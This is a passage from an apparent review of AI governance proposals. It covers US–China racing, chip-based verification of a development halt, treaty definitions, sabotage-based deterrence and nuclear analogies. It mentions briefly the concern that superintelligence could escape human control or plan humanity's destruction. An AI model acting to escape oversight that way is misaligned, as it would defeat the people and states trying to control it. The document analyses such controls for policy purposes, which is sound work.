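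Leonard Dung is an author of all three of these papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of them also rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that China is not racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. If they are right, an American crash programme might start the race it was meant to win, as the security dilemma predicts. But if China has a secret programme, an American pause would be much more dangerous than they suggest.

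### Checking that a rival has stopped

Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their model, although they accept that it could decide whether a halt is possible. Verification matters a great deal in the trust situation, because each state pauses only if it expects the other to.

Inspectors could not easily check software, which a developer can copy, hide or alter in minutes, so most proposals would have them count chips. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, and only a few companies make the chips. Mauricio Baker, who studied how governments verified nuclear treaties, thinks this could make verification manageable if governments develop the methods and institutions in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and because controls on chips no longer contain a trained model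 once somebody releases it.

Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. A similar experiment could let the United States and China try out ways of monitoring data centres before either had to rely on them. Both would worry about revealing secrets, so the instruments would need to measure computing power without showing what a company was computing.

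Better algorithms would gradually undermine any limit based on chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the number needed halves every year. After five years it would take about 3,000, which are far easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A verified halt might therefore delay superintelligence by some years, but states could not simply extend it until every scientist was satisfied.

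Negotiators would also have to define what they were banning. The Sanders–Casar bill covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector cannot detect either property by looking at a data centre. A treaty would probably have to limit computing power instead, which would ban some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

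A government that caught its rival cheating could respond with economic sanctions. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher response, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would deter the others from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. Schmidt and Wang made this proposal even though both had urged the United States to compete harder with China.

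Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about using threats of cyberattacks and missile strikes to stop states from developing superintelligence. Such threats could slow everyone down for a while, but laboratories will get better at resisting cyberattacks, which would leave only missile strikes. A government might also attack a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a forbidden model there.

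### What nuclear history can and cannot teach

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear policy. Hatz's review of 43 studies finds that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies ready-made ideas such as deterrence and the security dilemma, reminds people that governments once took very bold proposals seriously, and offers warnings.

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in the other side's lead. A halt agreed in 2026 would have locked in an American lead, because the United States had the best models and far more of the best chips. Chinese leaders might still accept a halt if they were frightened enough, but they would probably want something in return, such as looser chip controls.

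Nuclear institutions are harder to copy for AI than nuclear ideas are. Several people, including Sam Altman in 2023, have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Most of the studies that Hatz reviews stress the limits of this model. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, and it monitors materials that are much easier to track than software. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the first nuclear programmes. AI also changes faster than international bodies usually can, and no event has persuaded governments of its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

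Hatz's favourable view of the comparison warrants caution. The review includes only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so nearly all were written by people who already thought the exercise worthwhile. Nuclear weapons are also a single case, so nobody can test whether Stalin would have accepted a different American offer in 1946. Finally, Hatz completed the review in August 2025, before the call for a prohibition and before Claude Mythos. Governments now agree more about some of the dangers, especially cyberattacks, but they still do not agree that superintelligence could escape human control.
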